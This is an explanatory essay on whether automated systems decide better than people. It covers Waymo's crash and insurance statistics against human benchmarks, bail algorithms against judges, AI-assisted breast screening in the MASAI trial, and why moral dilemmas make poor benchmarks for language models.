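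In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the ways its situation differs from a human's. Such a professional does careful work even when nobody will check it, and is honest about mistakes. This standard is higher than the legal standard of a reasonable person, who usually only has to avoid causing harm through carelessness.

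The adjustment matters because a good professional's decision can be a bad rule for a machine. Suppose a locksmith opens a door for a woman who says she has lost her keys, and stories as convincing as hers are true 99 times out of 100. Few people would blame him if she turned out to be a burglar. But a language model that gave lock-picking instructions to a million people with equally convincing stories would help 10,000 burglars. Unlike the locksmith, it also could not look at the person's face, ask a neighbour or wait to see whether the person's key fitted once the door was open.

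It would be hard to measure whether a model meets this standard. Experienced professionals could grade its answers, but a lawyer and a social worker might disagree about what a good professional would tell a frightened client. Anthropic also chose the standard for its own models, whereas a company that wants to put driverless cars on British roads will have to satisfy the transport secretary.

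## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

The average driver is a low standard, but it is the only one for which researchers have enough data to compare crash rates on real roads. By that standard, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer in the cities where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and other companies publish too little data for anyone to tell whether their cars are safer.

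### How to compare crash rates

A fair comparison of crash rates between driverless cars and human drivers counts crashed vehicles per mile for both. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers, which raises the national human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

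The human miles also have to resemble the robotaxi's miles. Waymo uses human drivers' crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving downtown, it should be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

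Another problem is that people don't report every crash. The federal regulator NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of crashes that injure someone. Robotaxi companies have had to report much more minor collisions. In 41% of those Waymo reported (leaving out collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph. Researchers can either add an estimate of the missing human crashes or discard the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. For injury crashes, Waymo takes the first approach and divides the police figure by 0.68, so 100 recorded crashes become 147.

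Finally, researchers have to choose which outcome to compare. Minor crashes are common, but they are where the records for driverless cars and human drivers are hardest to compare. Deaths rarely go unrecorded, but there are few of them. Most studies therefore focus on injuries, airbag deployments or crashes serious enough to involve the police.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and how many Waymo's cars had, regardless of fault. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

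| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

For the first row, Waymo reports 94.82% fewer crashes than expected, or 55 fewer. The expected number was therefore about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482), so about three crashes occurred. The city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

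Three is such a small count that chance could easily have made it one or seven. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The reduction is therefore large, although the precise figure of 95% is uncertain. Two serious crashes since then would hardly change this conclusion. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then crossed into the path of a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In November an oncoming car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction in Phoenix (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June. If there were no other serious crashes in those months, the total would be five where human drivers would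 have had about 75, a reduction of 93%.

Chance matters less for the 183 injury crashes, where a similar calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because it is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 696 and the reduction to 74%. Waymo announced in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, but 841 is an estimate of the number of crashes avoided, not a minimum. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 513.

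### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes the other way, by discarding minor robotaxi crashes. They began with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. After they removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, crashes with a human driving and incidents that were not really crashes, 736 remained. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

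They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos with no human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes in which someone was injured, it was 81% lower.

The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues had some evidence that they were consistent. The records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The injury figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which nobody knew whether anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes, and adding none to the human side, would reduce the 81% to about 72%.

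The 68% is lower than Waymo's figures mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes, the IIHS figure of 81% is almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The results for individual cities are much further apart:

| City | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
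| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin result in the IIHS study means very little, because Waymo's cars had two crashes there and at the human rate would have had 1.9. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which drove mainly in the city itself, with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. They put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark, which is weighted towards the streets where its cars drive, is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the difference probably comes from where the human miles were driven.

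Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, since crowded streets are more dangerous for anyone. But it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on a model that Waymo's own researchers helped to develop. Waymo still did better than human drivers on the less favourable IIHS benchmark, which is reassuring.

The IIHS study is less reassuring about cyclists. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than human drivers', although the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset suggests cyclists are much safer around its cars, as the European expert group's rule would require.

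### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample were empty, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver in it.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to measure how much empty driverless cars affect comparisons of crash severity. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven ones. When the driverless car had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity.

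This doesn't mean that they explain 42% of the reduction in injury crashes, since most of that reduction comes from having fewer crashes overall. As a rough estimate, if every Waymo had carried someone and injuries had been as common as in Jang's occupied cars, Waymo's injury crashes would have been about 56% higher, and its 82% reduction would have been 72%. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in speed and route, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

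### Insurance claims and fault

None of these figures accounts for who caused the crash. Insurance claims come closer, because a liability claim is a demand that the car's owner pay for harm to somebody else. Insurance claims also do not depend on the police.

Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with a human baseline from more than 500,000 claims. According to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It had nine property claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 75 and about 25, respectively. Compared with people driving recent models, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the safety equipment in newer cars explains little of its advantage.

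An earlier study of Waymo's cars with Swiss Re covered only 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises it for relying on estimates of how far the insured human drivers had travelled. If those drivers travelled farther than Swiss Re estimated, their claim rate was lower than the study reported and Waymo's advantage was smaller.

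Crash descriptions also suggest that other people cause most of Waymo's crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one crash, the Santa Monica collision, in which a moving Waymo hit someone or something and could plausibly have been to blame.

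However, companies write these descriptions themselves, and Jang found that this affects how readers interpret them. He had a language model identify the striking vehicle from the text. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the points of contact to analyze rear-end crashes. Automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them, while for human drivers the ratio is one to one.

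A car that often brakes for no good reason would look better on this measure, because more drivers would hit it from behind. Waymo's own figures don't rule this out. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections where 404 were expected, a 96% reduction, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where 169 were expected, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Koopman and Widen's warning against judging safety by legal fault alone applies to crashes like these.

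### Roads, drivers and mileage

Quartz notes that Waymo's results come from city streets that the company had mapped beforehand. They exclude freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The results therefore don't show that the cars would do as well on an icy country road.

Waymo says it cannot compare its cars' crash rate with that of attentive, unimpaired drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. In the invented example used earlier to compare benchmarks, such drivers had 47% fewer crashes than average. If the same were true of real drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction would be 66% against attentive drivers, and the 68% in the IIHS study would be 39%. Attentive drivers would match Waymo on injury crashes only if lapses and impairment accounted for more than four-fifths of the human crash rate. That seems unlikely, partly because careful drivers also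 get hit by other people.

Both studies rely on Waymo for its mileage, so the IIHS study is not completely independent. But the 68% reduction would disappear entirely only if Waymo's cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million the company reported. An error of that size would be hard to hide from auditors and regulators.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

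Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. We can use the U.S. road death rate to estimate how far it would need to drive. That rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

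If a fleet would normally have three deaths over some distance, it has about a 5% chance of having none. A fleet without any deaths therefore has to drive far enough for human drivers to have about three (2.996, to be exact) before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is lower:

2.996 ÷ (1.10 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 272 million miles

The requirement rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would put the requirement at about 303 million miles.

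Waymo had driven about 272 million miles by June 2026, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing a man, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. That September a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was then hit by another car. If Waymo counted both crashes, they are two of its three serious crashes. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but human death rates also include crashes in which the driver was blameless. With these two deaths included, the required distance rises to about 572 million miles.

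The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. In the IIHS data, 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the streets studied. A fatal crash between two cars counts twice here, which is one reason the figure is so much higher than the national rate. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were no safer than that, there would still be about a 6% chance of their having two or fewer. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but it is not yet conclusive, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably.

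### Failures that crash rates miss

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

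This crash would not count in Waymo's comparison, even if it had happened on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding such crashes is fair in one sense, since police data also leave out drivers who cause a crash without being in it. But if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than human drivers do, the comparison will underestimate the harm they cause.

Other failures may cause no crash. A teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A human driver would have moved the car when he shouted. Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses. The company recalled its software over this in December 2025, but *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports later incidents. The crash data also omit a Waymo that blocked an ambulance.

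Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, but they do not all share one fault, as Waymo's cars did at the dark junctions in San Francisco. These failures are a good reason to record near misses, blocked roads and traffic violations as well as crashes. But the failures would have to be very harmful to outweigh about 50 serious crashes avoided.

### Other companies

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes for Amazon's Zoox and 50 for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether those counts are high or low.

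Understanding AI found five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, including crashes with a safety driver on board. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none over the following months, but it redacts its crash descriptions.

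China's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without human drivers, which would be enough for a useful comparison. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and according to Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, censors remove posts about automated cars crashing. In April the company's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

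Waymo's record does not show how safe other systems are. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only six of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

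## Do algorithms decide better than judges and doctors?

Driverless cars and human drivers both leave crash records, so researchers can compare them on real roads. Bail decisions are harder to compare. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court, which is what the judge was trying to predict.

### What the records leave out

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 bail cases and releases 700 defendants, 140 of whom (20%) miss court. An algorithm would also release 700 defendants, including 600 whom the judge releases. Of those 600, 90 miss court. The judge jails the other 100, so we can only guess how many of them would have missed court.

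| How many of the 100 would have missed court | Algorithm's total | Algorithm's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12.9% |
| 15 | 105 | 15.0% |
| 50 | 140 | 20.0% |
| All | 190 | 27.1% |

The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 12.9% to 27.1%, so the raw data cannot show whether the algorithm or humans decide better. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because outcomes ("labels") exist only where past human decisions allowed them to occur.

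The algorithm does better than the judge only if fewer than 50 of the 100 people the judge jailed would have missed court. We can estimate that number from the 600 who were released, who missed court at a rate of 15%. If the other 100 look much the same on paper, we might expect 15 of them to miss court too, and the algorithm would comfortably beat the judge. But this estimate may be too low, because the judge may have jailed those people for something that was not on paper, such as a remark about moving abroad.

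### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018). They had data on 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained software to predict whether a defendant would miss court, based on his age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on cases it had not seen. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of missing court, not the risk of a new crime.

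The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the software put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have known it and thought that jail was worse.

To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that a defendant's judge depends on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower. The researchers started with the defendants the most lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched that of the stricter judges. This avoids the selective labels problem, because the algorithm only jails people whose behaviour after release is on record.

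The stricter judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9% compared with the lenient ones. The algorithm would have reduced them by 20.1% with the same number of people in jail. If the stricter judges had jailed people in order of risk, all their additional detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

The method assumes that lenient judges are not unusually good at noticing warning signs missing from the data. If they were, the people they released would be more reliable than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked and found no such difference.

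They also simulated an algorithm that made every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. They estimated those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. By this estimate, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without any more missed court dates. The researchers then tried the least favourable assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The algorithm could still reduce missed court dates by about 14% or jail about 19% fewer people, because most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whose outcomes were known.

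These gains are simulated, and they assume that judges would follow every recommendation. But New York's judges already had recommendations from a six-item checklist, so the algorithm was compared with people who had some help. Results from 40 large US counties were similar but smaller. There, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates and re-arrests by 18.8% with the same number of people in jail.

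The judges seem to err partly because they are inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges themselves, presumably because it followed their usual practice without their occasional lapses. Manchanda and colleagues found large differences between Texas magistrates in similar bail cases. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. But the study did not measure what defendants did after release, so it cannot show which magistrate was right, or whether an algorithm would have done better than either.

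### Testing judges one at a time

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, which makes it hard to separate poor predictions from unusual priorities. A judge who releases many risky young people may be bad at judging risk, or may care more than her colleagues about keeping young people out of jail. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out when researchers can tell the difference.

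Without further assumptions, judges' decisions can never show that they made mistakes, because some combination of aims and information only the judge had could justify any pattern of decisions. Rambachan therefore assumes that a few characteristics, such as race and age, may affect how much a judge minds jailing someone, while the rest, such as earlier missed court dates, matter only for predicting what the defendant will do. He then looks for judges who jail people from one group while releasing riskier people from another group of the same race and age.

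This requires some idea of what the jailed people would have done, and lenient judges help to provide it. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with similar records:

- The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 miss court. If she had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have missed court.
- The strict judge releases 60, and 9 miss court. His 100 defendants are much like hers, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 he jailed would have missed court, or 23% to 48%.

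Now suppose the strict judge also releases people of the same race and age who have worse records. If 55% of them miss court, he has released a riskier group than one he jailed, in which at most 48% would have missed court. If Rambachan's assumption holds, neither the judge's priorities nor anything he noticed in the courtroom can justify this.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total. At least 20% of these judges, or five of the 25, made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. The figure is 48% without a correction for the number of tests, and at least 64% if the judges were also trying to prevent re-arrests. The remaining judges did not necessarily predict well, because the test detects only mistakes that cannot be explained in any way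 its assumptions allow.

The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved the safest and riskiest fifths of defendants, and every judge passed when the test included only the defendants in between.

This pattern affects which decisions an algorithm should take over. Rambachan (2022), in an earlier version of his paper, estimated the effect of letting an algorithm make decisions for judges who made systematic mistakes. Automating only their decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants never worsened a combined measure of missed court dates and detention, and improved it by up to 20%. Automating all their decisions could worsen it by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to unnecessary detention. But these are worst-case estimates, which count unknown outcomes against the algorithm, and there are more of those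 when it releases people whom judges jailed. The 25% may therefore partly reflect missing information rather than bad decisions.

New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may do better or worse than those in either study.

### When judges want more than court attendance

A judge might release a single mother who will probably miss court, because jailing her would put her children into care. An algorithm that jailed her would improve the attendance figures, but the judge would not have made a prediction mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. It arises whenever researchers score a decision by one outcome but the decision-maker also cared about other outcomes.

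They chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task, and they checked the most obvious other aims a judge might have. Their algorithm ranked people only by the risk of missing court, but it would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. The share of the jail population that was Black or Hispanic would have risen slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but the researchers could prevent any increase with almost no loss of accuracy. The judges were also not a racially neutral baseline. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York arose because Black defendants were released less often than white defendants of equal risk. Differences in risk did not explain that part of the gap.

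Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. This is weak evidence, because judges might also follow guidelines to protect themselves from blame if someone they release commits a terrible crime.

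The New York results therefore hold up well if judges were trying to prevent crime, but less well if they were trying to spare families. The finding about systematic mistakes is a little more reliable because it allows for some differences in aims. But it could still be wrong about a judge who often releases people like the single mother, whose family circumstances make her more likely to miss court and also make jailing her more harmful.

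The objection is much more serious for sentencing, where judges also consider retribution, deterrence and remorse. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia. They estimated that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert low-risk offenders from prison, sentences would have been shorter and slightly more people would have reoffended. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of punishment. The estimate also assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score, the same assumption that could mislead us about the 100 jailed defendants.

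### Predictions by people with no training

Experiments can avoid the problem of wider aims by asking people only for a prediction. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida, and asked them to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The researchers knew who had been arrested again, so they could score every prediction. They compared the participants' accuracy with that of COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use.

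The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Pooling several people's answers about each defendant raised their accuracy to 67%, statistically indistinguishable from COMPAS. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants had seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS used 137. Dressel concluded that courts should question whether to use such tools at all.

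In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw only a few useful facts, and after every answer they learned whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. Nearly half of the defendants were arrested again, so participants did not have to adjust for a low rate of reoffending. The new study varied all three conditions and collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people.

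With the original data and immediate feedback, Lin and colleagues got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid. People were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. COMPAS did better than people at predicting re-arrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants. It was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. The participants knew that violent re-arrest was rare but still predicted it far too often.

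Anyone could match the 89% by predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence. A better test is whether the predictions rank people who reoffend as riskier than people who don't. In one dataset where reoffending was rare, participants received fuller descriptions of defendants, including their work and drug use, but no feedback. The half they rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. For the LSI-R, an existing risk tool, the figure was 74%, and for the researchers' own model it was 80%.

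The feedback does not seem to be the main reason people did so well in the original experiment, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it probably explains the result. Removing it from the original data lowered accuracy only from 64% to 62%. The even split between people who were and were not arrested again probably matters more. None of these experiments tested judges, who have experience but also have to deal with lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and a defendant's manner in court.

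### Judges who can overrule the algorithm

Courts usually give the algorithm's recommendation to a judge, who may ignore it. An accurate algorithm may therefore change very little, and a poor one may do less harm than one would expect from its error rate.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, which requires no deposit. The recommendation came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history.

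Random assignment gets round selective labels in a neat way. Let F be the number of people released on a signature who miss court, B the number who have to post cash bail, and K the number who would miss court if the judge released everyone on a signature. The judge makes F mistakes by releasing people who then miss court. Of the B people with cash bail, K − F would have missed court, so the other B − (K − F) did not need it. The total number of mistakes is:

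F + B − (K − F) = 2F + B − K

Nobody knows K, but it should be about the same with and without the advice, so it cancels when we subtract one total from the other. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the advice, the judge sets cash bail 300 times and 140 released people miss court. In 1,000 cases with it, she sets cash bail 280 times and 145 released people miss court. She makes 580 − K mistakes without the advice and 570 − K with it, so the advice prevented ten mistakes.

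In the real trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, partly because it changed few decisions. The table, based on the trial's published counts, shows how often the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation.

| PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |

Following the PSA's advice more closely would probably not have helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe what would have happened if the PSA had made every decision, but they could bound the result because the outcome was uncertain only in cases where the PSA and the judge disagreed. On its own, the PSA would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly by demanding cash bail unnecessarily. A language model they tested also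 did worse than the judge, but it dates from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable.

This result does not contradict the New York study. The PSA is a simple points system, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a much more flexible model on hundreds of thousands of local cases. They also compared their model with judges at the same release rate, but in Dane County the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in only 25% of the cases where she did not see the advice. The PSA might have made fewer mistakes with a more lenient cut-off, even if it ranked defendants in the same order.

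Some judges are better than others at knowing when to overrule an algorithm. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang on judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendation. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, some of the 62 judges in the study did better than the algorithm. Both these judges and the less successful ones used information that the algorithm lacked. The successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well.

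Overrides can also be unfair. In Virginia, judges who departed from the sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. A study described in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* found that New York judges were more likely to ignore a release recommendation if the defendant was Black. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* summarises an experiment with invented cases in which seeing a risk score made judges less likely to imprison a wealthy defendant (44% instead of 60%) and more likely to imprison a poor one (61% instead of 46%). So even a tool that is equally accurate for rich and poor defendants could widen the gap between them.

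Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on judges. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that linked risk tools to somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They found no sign that judges relied on the tools too much. In Virginia, the tool's influence on judges shrank over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it. This is reassuring about automation bias in courts, but judges also provide little safeguard if they ignore good advice.

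### Breast screening

Doctors can face the selective labels problem too, since nobody learns whether a patient they chose not to test had the disease. Screening largely avoids this problem. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests, and if a radiologist wrongly clears her, the cancer usually becomes apparent later. A judge who jails someone, by contrast, prevents the outcome she was trying to predict.

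The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. The group screened with software needed 44% fewer readings.

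The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. They reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
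| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported group therefore did not do substantially worse by this measure, but it is unclear whether it did better. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm, so the radiologists with AI did not find more cancers by recalling many more healthy women.

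The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% should be interpreted cautiously. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as many. Most of the additional cancers probably grew more slowly. Finding a slow cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment for something that would never have harmed her, and two years is too short to tell which.

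Radiologists made the decisions in both MASAI groups, so the trial did not compare a machine with a doctor. How people use the software can matter as much as how accurate it is. The bias checklist also describes a program for distinguishing types of liver cancer, which made pathologists more accurate when its prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The Swedish results are good evidence for giving radiologists this kind of help, but not for letting the software read mammograms on its own.

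## Comparing humans and language models on moral dilemmas

Researchers can sometimes check a judge's or doctor's prediction against what happens later. But if a language model's answer (the model being software such as ChatGPT that generates text) is to push the man off the footbridge, and most people would not push him, no later event will show which answer is wrong. Researchers still compare models with people on moral dilemmas, often by measuring how closely a model's answers match the human average.

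### Why a survey is not an answer key

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks many of these comparisons misunderstand what thought experiments are for. His paper *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* begins with AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. A benchmark for recognising pictures of fruit works because somebody knows which pictures show apples. Researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks treat people's usual answers as if they were correct in the same way.

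LaCroix borrows Daniel Dennett's term "intuition pump" for thought experiments like Foot's runaway tram, which was not meant to settle how to steer trams. A philosopher varies a case until people's reactions change, then asks which difference changed them. The conclusion is that if you have these intuitions, this principle explains them. Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties explains why someone would turn the tram but not frame an innocent man. If a reader would do both, LaCroix thinks it is misguided to ask whether the reader or Foot has made a mistake. He holds that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so it is a category mistake to mark a machine's answer right or wrong.

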